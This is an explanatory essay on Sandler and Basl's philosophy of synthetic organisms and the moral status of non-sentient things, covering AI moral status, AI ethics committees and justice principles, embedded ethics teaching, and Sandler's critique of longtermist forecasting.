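In *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?*, Sandler (2012) asks whether being made by people affects an organism's intrinsic value. The answer depends on the kind of value. In *The Ethics of Species* he holds that every individual living thing has inherent worth, even if someone made it and it can't feel anything. Natural historical value depends on an evolutionary past, so an organism built from scratch may have none, although one assembled from evolved parts can have some. Subjective value can also depend on origin, since people may care about a wild orchid partly because no one designed it.

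Preston (2008) treats the break with evolutionary history as more serious. He argues that synthetic organisms don't descend with modification from earlier organisms, so environmental ethicists who value that history may see synthetic biology as a moral "line in the sand." Sandler can agree that these organisms lack one kind of value, but they may have others, and the lack doesn't show that making them was wrong. In *Artifactual species*, Sandler (2012) says that people should judge each project by its risks and benefits.

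### Goals without feelings

In their 2013 paper, *The good of non-sentient entities*, Basl and Sandler ask whether a synthetic organism has a good of its own. The paper concerns entities that can't have experiences such as pain or pleasure. Basl and Sandler argue that sunlight, for example, can be in a maple's interest even though the maple can't take an interest in anything.

They explain this with an etiological account, on which a part has a purpose because of the selection history that explains why it exists. Flowers make nectar because nectar attracted pollinators to their ancestors, so attracting pollinators is what nectar is for. The argument runs as follows:

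1. The parts and processes of non-sentient organisms exist because of what they did for those organisms' ancestors.
2. If a thing's parts and processes have this kind of selection history, the thing is goal-directed.
3. If a thing is goal-directed, it has a good of its own, and its goals determine what is good for it.
4. Therefore, non-sentient organisms have a good of their own.

Synthetic organisms pass the same test, because their designers chose their parts for what those parts do. But a wheelbarrow also passes, because someone gave it two handles so that a person could push it. If selection for a purpose is enough, nearly all artifacts have a good of their own.

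One objection to the opening premise is that evolution doesn't work by selection alone. Some traits spread by chance, and others are useful for something they didn't evolve to do. Basl and Sandler reply that selection can make an organism goal-directed even when other forces also shaped it. This seems right, since a maple can be goal-directed even if some details of its leaves serve no purpose.

The philosopher Christopher Boorse challenged the link between selection and purpose. He imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a hose carrying chlorine but passes out from the gas before he can fix it. The leak remains because it releases gas, yet releasing gas isn't its purpose. Basl and Sandler answer that a part's purpose depends on why it came to exist, and the leak didn't come to exist because it releases gas.

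That reply has the odd implication that nothing could be good or bad for a flower that came together by pure chance, even if it were identical to an ordinary flower and acid would kill it just as quickly. The flower would have no selection history, which the etiological account requires. Basl and Sandler accept this because they know of no better explanation of why acid rain is bad for a maple. Basl had already defended the account on his own in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*.

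The remaining premise, that anything goal-directed has a good of its own, is the easiest to doubt, because an artifact's goals may belong to the people who made it. Katz (1993), in *Artefacts and Functions*, holds that people judge artifacts only by their usefulness, while natural things have an independent existence that people can appreciate. Basl and Sandler point out that alkaline soil is bad for blueberry bushes, even though people bred the bushes for their fruit. So the fact that people gave something its goal doesn't show that the goal is theirs.

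A critic can accept this about blueberries but deny it about cars, because blueberries are alive. Basl and Sandler ask why being alive matters. They note that computers also respond to changes and repair some faults, and that requiring metabolism may just be another way of requiring life.

Some philosophers now give a fuller answer, that a thing has a good of its own if it continually produces and maintains itself. A bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself to exist, while a car engine doesn't make its own parts. On this view the chance flower also has a good of its own, so the view avoids two of the strangest results of the etiological account. It is the most serious challenge to the 2013 argument, which depends heavily on the lack of a good alternative.

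### What the argument costs

Basl and Sandler accept that cars, bombs and thermostats have goods of their own. To make this seem less strange, they imagine a world in which humans have died out. Sitting in water still seems bad for a cast-iron pan, they say, even though no one will ever cook with it again.

They add that having a good of one's own is necessary for moral status but not sufficient. The good of an artifact might have a weaker claim on people than the good of a plant, or none at all, and they leave that question open.

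Basl later used the same reasoning against biocentrism, the view that all living things have moral status. According to a review of his 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, he argues that biocentrists who reject the etiological account can't explain how a plant can have a good of its own, while those who accept it must also give moral status to many things that he thinks no one would want to include. Basl concludes that people should abandon biocentrism.

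This is hard to reconcile with Sandler's 2012 view that all living things have inherent worth. He needs a reason why people should give moral weight to a bacterium's good but not to a toaster's. The 2013 paper allows for such a reason but doesn't give one. Sandler could say that a bacterium's good has so little weight that it rarely affects what anyone should do, but that wouldn't explain why a toaster's good has none.

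According to PhilPeople, Basl raised another problem in 2017, arguing that grounding goals in natural selection undermines the view that organisms have goals but biological groups don't. If he is right, the account he and Sandler defended makes it harder to deny that groups of organisms, perhaps including species, have interests.

### Whether AI could have moral status

The 2013 argument seems to apply to AI too. Engineers choose a chatbot's parts for what they do, and training keeps the settings that improve its performance. A chatbot would therefore have a good of its own, as a thermostat does, whether or not it is sentient.

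Northeastern University's Ethics Institute lists no publications for Basl and Sandler's project on the moral status of AI. The closest published work is Basl's *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About* (2014). According to PhilPeople, he argues that people should treat current machines as mere machines, meaning as though they lack the capacities that produce psychological interests, such as an interest in avoiding pain. As his title suggests, he doesn't think people need to care about any other interests these machines might have.

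This is Basl's view. Sandler didn't co-write the paper, which is about the machines of 2014. Today's AI systems can do far more, so anyone applying Basl's test to them has to reassess their capacities. *AI As a Moral Right-Holder* (2020), also on Basl's PhilPeople page, takes a skeptical view of rights for the AI of its time. It considers a theory on which AI systems can have rights only if they have interests.

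The idea of a good of one's own also figures in a dispute about AI companions. Lott and Hasselberger argued in 2025 that a person can't be friends with an AI, because friendship requires a kind of care that is impossible toward something without a good of its own. Basl and his co-authors reply that this overlooks several possibilities. The 2013 argument could be used to challenge the premise that an AI has no good of its own. But on that argument a chatbot has a good only in the sense that a cast-iron pan has one, and wanting a chatbot to run well is very different from caring about a friend.

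## Turning AI ethics principles into practice

Sandler's publications on AI deal more with what companies and public agencies owe the people their systems affect than with what people might owe an AI system. By 2019 many organizations had published AI principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency, but they had made little progress in changing their products and decisions to match. Sandler had criticized a similar gap in the US nanotechnology program more than a decade earlier.

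Sandler and Basl wrote two reports about turning AI ethics principles into practice. In Northeastern University's *Why do companies struggle with ethical artificial intelligence?*, Basl explained that the first is about building the capacity to oversee AI, and the second is about part of the work this capacity makes possible.

### Building an ethics committee

The first report, Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees*, came out in 2019. Sandler and Basl produced it with the consulting company Accenture, where Steven Tiell was in charge of responsible innovation.

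Sandler and Basl begin with the law because most organizations treated data ethics as complying with privacy rules. They call compliance the minimum. The law lags behind the technology, so employees often face a decision before any rule covers it, and the public expects more than legality. Suppose a hospital wants to train a system on old patient records to predict who will miss appointments. Its lawyers may find nothing illegal in the plan, but patients could still object that nobody told them.

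To deal with such cases, an organization needs ethics capacity, meaning the people, skills and procedures to find and handle ethical problems. A committee is one way to build this capacity. Others include training employees, auditing AI systems and appointing a senior officer. Sandler and Basl think these work best in combination.

Their main model is the institutional review board, which oversees research on human subjects. The US created these boards after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis studies, in which researchers misled vulnerable people and exposed them to unnecessary risks. Regulators based the new rules on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. They couldn't write a law for every possible experiment, so they had the boards judge each one. A study under a board's authority can't start without its approval.

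Committees on embryonic stem cell research are a closer parallel, because federal law doesn't require them. In 2001 the US government restricted funding for this research but issued no guidance on its distinctive ethical issues. The National Academies, which advise the country on science, brought experts together to write guidelines, and that work led to the committees.

Sandler and Basl don't recommend one design for AI. They set out five questions that an organization has to answer:

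1. Function: why does the organization want a committee? A group that advises executives on broad policy needs different members and powers from one that rules on particular products.
2. Ethical content: which values and principles should guide it? A financial company might start from fairness and adopt the principle that irrelevant facts, such as an applicant's name or neighborhood, must not affect a decision. It could then commit to telling applicants which factors did.
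3. Membership: who should serve? The suggested mix is experts in technology, ethics, law and the relevant field, sometimes with members of the public. Committees on animal and stem cell research often include an outsider, who is free of pressure from the organization.
4. Position and powers: to whom does the committee report, which projects does it review, and what can it do about them?
5. Procedures: what must project teams submit, how do members vote, can they publish a dissent, and who audits the committee? One suggestion is for auditors to give it test cases.

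The committee's powers could vary. In the weakest version, teams choose whether to consult it and can ignore its advice. In the strongest, teams have to submit their plans, and the committee can halt a product launch until they fix any problems it finds. Sandler and Basl think such strong powers may be appropriate only for sensitive projects with wide effects, because they would slow down other projects. An organization might require consultation on facial recognition, data about children or AI decisions about who receives a benefit, but not on supply chain software, although its developers could still ask for a review.

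Sandler and Basl also let each organization choose its own measure of success, such as lower legal risk or better outcomes for society. A committee that keeps a company out of court has succeeded by the first measure but not the second if the company's AI still harms people.

The report by Northeastern researchers and Accenture acknowledged that no data or AI ethics committee yet had an established record of working well. In Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map*, Sandler called the report a start and said an organization "can't just throw together a few people with ethical expertise."

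### What a commitment to justice requires

Even a well-designed committee needs to know what its principles mean. In *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics*, Basl, Sandler and Tiell (2021) argue that a principle such as justice can't guide anyone until it has normative content, meaning a precise statement of what it requires in a particular setting. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the report, with Tiell as contributing editor.

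Their model is informed consent in medicine, which protects patients' autonomy, or their right to make decisions about their own lives. A doctor who knows only that patients must consent doesn't yet know what to do. Bioethicists have therefore divided informed consent into three conditions:

- Disclosure: the patient receives clear, accurate and relevant information.
- Comprehension: the information comes in a form the patient can understand.
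- Voluntariness: the patient decides without coercion or undue influence.

Each condition raises questions, such as how strongly a doctor can recommend a treatment before the advice becomes pressure. The answers depend on the setting. In an emergency, doctors can often treat an unconscious patient without consent, because respect for the patient's life justifies it. But if the patient has left valid instructions refusing the treatment, respect for autonomy may take priority. After several decades, hospitals and professional bodies are still refining these standards.

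Basl and colleagues expect AI principles to need the same kind of work. They ground justice in the equal worth and political standing of all people, but this value supports many narrower principles. In schools, the most important one is often equal opportunity; in politics, it is often equal participation; and in some social services, it is often helping the worst-off. So they ask which principles apply in a given setting, rather than which one is the true meaning of justice.

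They compare a private lender with a public social service agency. Both use AI to assess applications, and both commit to justice. At a minimum, the lender has to avoid discrimination and give people equal treatment and access. It might also encourage applications from a wide range of communities, explain its refusals and submit to regular audits. The agency has to do more, because its mission is to provide benefits to people in need. It should presume that applicants are eligible, help them apply, look for people who are missing out and offer a way to appeal.

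Suppose an AI system rejects a man's application because he left out a document. A lender may have treated him fairly if it applies the same rule to everyone and tells him what was missing. A benefits agency should also help him claim the benefit, because he may be entitled to it. The two organizations might therefore need different systems, even if they start with the same software. The lender may also have further duties, such as making amends if it has a history of turning away certain groups.

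An organization can also choose the wrong measure of fairness. Basl and colleagues discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. It was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but made different kinds of mistakes. A hypothetical system might assess 100 people from each group and get 20 wrong in both. If 15 of the mistakes about Black defendants are false alarms, compared with 5 of those about white defendants, the system is equally accurate but puts three times as many Black defendants at risk of undeserved detention. Basl and colleagues think the false alarms matter more to justice here than equal accuracy.

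They give two reasons why developers can't fully reduce justice to an algorithm. First, no single formula or fixed ranking of principles works in every setting, so people have to decide which principles matter. Second, even after people have decided, an algorithm often can't capture everything that matters. The necessary data may not exist, or collecting it may be unethical. Some considerations can't be expressed mathematically, and others require a person to take responsibility for the decision.

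Some of these obstacles are smaller than they were in 2021. Developers can now give a language model written principles and a description of a case, so the system can take into account considerations that don't fit into a formula. But better technology doesn't remove the need for someone to take responsibility, because responsibility depends on who makes the decision rather than how well they make it.

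Basl and colleagues conclude that justice sometimes requires not using AI at all, even when it would be more accurate or efficient. Their example is trial by jury, which justice might require even if an algorithm were better at telling the guilty from the innocent. This has a serious drawback, since juries would convict some innocent people whom the algorithm would have cleared. They don't say how much accuracy is worth giving up.

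They treat transparency the same way. A rejected loan applicant needs to know why, both to check that the decision was fair and to do better next time. A patient might reasonably accept a diagnostic tool that nobody can interpret if it is much more accurate than the alternatives and its users are open about why they chose it.

Sandler has also asked what social media companies are trying to achieve when they label posts as false or disputed. Wihbey, Kopec and Sandler argue in *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media* that the labels should both slow the spread of misinformation and help users judge sources for themselves. A gift from Facebook paid for part of that work.

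### Whether company ethics bodies are just for show

Many critics doubt that companies will do any of this. The media scholar Luke Munn pointed to more than 80 lists of AI principles and complained that most are vague and often lack any way to put them into practice (discussed in Hendrix 2022, *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics*). Sandler and Basl largely agree. In the 2021 report, they call principles without specific content and the capacity to act on them "ethics washing," or using ethical language to look responsible without changing what the company does.

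The harder criticism to answer is that a committee can be ethics washing too. The company chooses the members, sets their powers and can dismiss them. In 2019 employees objected to some members of Google's new AI ethics board, and Google scrapped it one week after announcing it. A better selection process, which Sandler and Basl recommend, might have avoided that dispute, but Google could still have closed the board whenever it liked. A university can't close a review board that federal law requires, so the comparison with medical research is weakest on independence.

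In the university's 2021 article, Basl replies that most companies mean well but lack resources and don't know which of the many measures of fairness would serve their aims. On this view, the reports are useful because they give well-meaning companies a process to follow. He said Microsoft had a good approach "on paper," citing its ethics board and researchers. Both are signs of effort, but they don't show that the board has changed any products.

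This reply doesn't help with a company that would lose money by acting ethically. The 2019 report appeals mainly to self-interest, arguing that responsible companies will earn trust and can help shape good governance instead of inviting strict oversight. By 2021 Basl was predicting that "regulation is going to have to come," and he and Sandler suggested that a federal agency might step in. This position is more realistic because a legal requirement gives a committee some protection when following its advice would be expensive.

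Committees may also find it hard to raise concerns they can't measure. Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including developers and activists, for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* and found that some AI ethics practices gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. If that is common, companies are most likely to neglect the parts of justice that Basl and Sandler say an algorithm can't capture.

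Both reports are now best read as proposals from an earlier period. Neither includes results from a working AI committee, and both appeared before ChatGPT. Their examples are mostly systems built for one job, such as screening applicants. A review works well when a team can describe what its system is for, but a general-purpose model is harder to review this way because customers will find uses its developers never listed.

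In 2022 Sandler and Basl joined the AI Ethics Advisory Board, a group of more than 40 experts that Northeastern's Institute for Experiential AI set up for companies to consult. Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy* (2022) reported that the board would assign a small team to each request. Its co-chair Cansu Canca said in Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future* that it was "not a review board or a compliance board," which puts it near the weak end of the range in the 2019 report. An outside board is harder for a client to control, but TechTarget noted that many organizations might prefer to keep such discussions in-house.

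### Training people to do the work

Committees and regulators need people who understand both ethics and computing. Since 2019, Northeastern's philosophers and computer scientists have taught short ethics modules inside ordinary computer science courses, because students have little room for a separate ethics course and many find such courses irrelevant.

The modules challenge several beliefs that the instructors often heard in class: that technology is a neutral tool, that ethics is a job for the compliance department, that the law settles what is right, and that every ethical problem has a technical fix. In one session of an AI course, students discussed whom a self-driving car should hit if it can't avoid everyone, then worked out who has a stake in such cars and how their interests conflict. In another, they looked for sources of bias in facial recognition and other automated tools.

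*The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the program in the fall of 2021. Sandler and Basl were among its 14 authors, and *Big Data & Society* published it in 2023. The team registered its plan in advance and studied seven sections of five courses, with a starting enrollment of 462. Each module took one or two 100-minute class sessions.

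The paper reports that the modules had a positive effect on students' moral attitudes, and that students felt more motivated and better prepared to handle ethical issues at work. This is encouraging for so little teaching time. But the study didn't follow students into their jobs, so it doesn't show whether they were actually better prepared or designed anything differently. The paper describes the work as an early step.

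The Ethics Institute also trains graduate students through AI and Data Ethics (AIDE) Summer, a nine-week program in Boston. In 2023, a dozen students studied privacy, algorithmic fairness and the technical basics of AI there. According to Northeastern Global News, the National Science Foundation (NSF) provided $299,375 and then another $59,874 to admit more students, enough to run the program for three years.

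Sandler said in 2023 that Northeastern was trying to build AI and data ethics as a field, much as others had created bioethics in the 1970s. He pointed out that people regularly call for fair and transparent AI, but researchers are still working out what those words require. The comparison with bioethics works well for research and training, but bioethicists also benefited from laws that required hospitals and universities to review research on human subjects. When Sandler and Basl wrote their 2019 report, few laws created a similar demand for AI ethicists.

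AIDE has continued beyond its first grants. The Institute scheduled the 2026 program for June 1 to July 31, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Northeastern's computer science college, according to PhilEvents' *AI and Data Ethics Summer Training Program*. In December 2026, the Northeastern Ethics Institute's *AIDE Summer* described a program that also covers the philosophy of science of AI.

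Two of the largest recent grants went to Sandler's colleagues. Daily Nous' *Two Substantial AI-Related Grants for Northeastern University Philosophers* (2025) reported that the Sloan Foundation gave $400,000 to Basl and the philosopher Kathleen Creel for AIDE and a related summer school. The NSF awarded $1.47 million to launch the Center for Responsible AI and Governance, which brings together several institutions and companies. Basl leads its Northeastern site.

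### Forecasts of the far future

Neither of Sandler and Basl's reports discusses superintelligence or the loss of human control over AI. One of Sandler's public remarks could be mistaken for a comment on these subjects.

*Here's What's Wrong with Effective Altruism* (Marris, 2023) criticizes a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Some of its members are longtermists, who give great weight to the huge number of people who may live in the future and worry that AI could destroy humanity. Marris objects to putting probabilities on events more than 1,000 years away, such as the philosopher William MacAskill's estimate of a 10% chance that civilization will last more than a million years. Sandler called such calculations "epistemic arrogance," meaning that the people who make them claim to know more than anyone does.

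MacAskill answers that so many lives are at stake that people should try to help even if they will probably fail. But this still requires estimating whether an action would help or do harm, and Sandler complains that nobody can do this so far ahead. A forecast that AI will escape human control within a few years is different, because researchers can test today's systems for warning signs and will soon learn whether the forecast was right. Sandler's remark doesn't show what he thinks of such forecasts.

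He also objected to measuring everything by suffering, telling Marris that the world "isn't reducible to a single parameter." He and Basl had taken a similar view in 2021, denying that an AI system could use any single formula to determine what justice requires.
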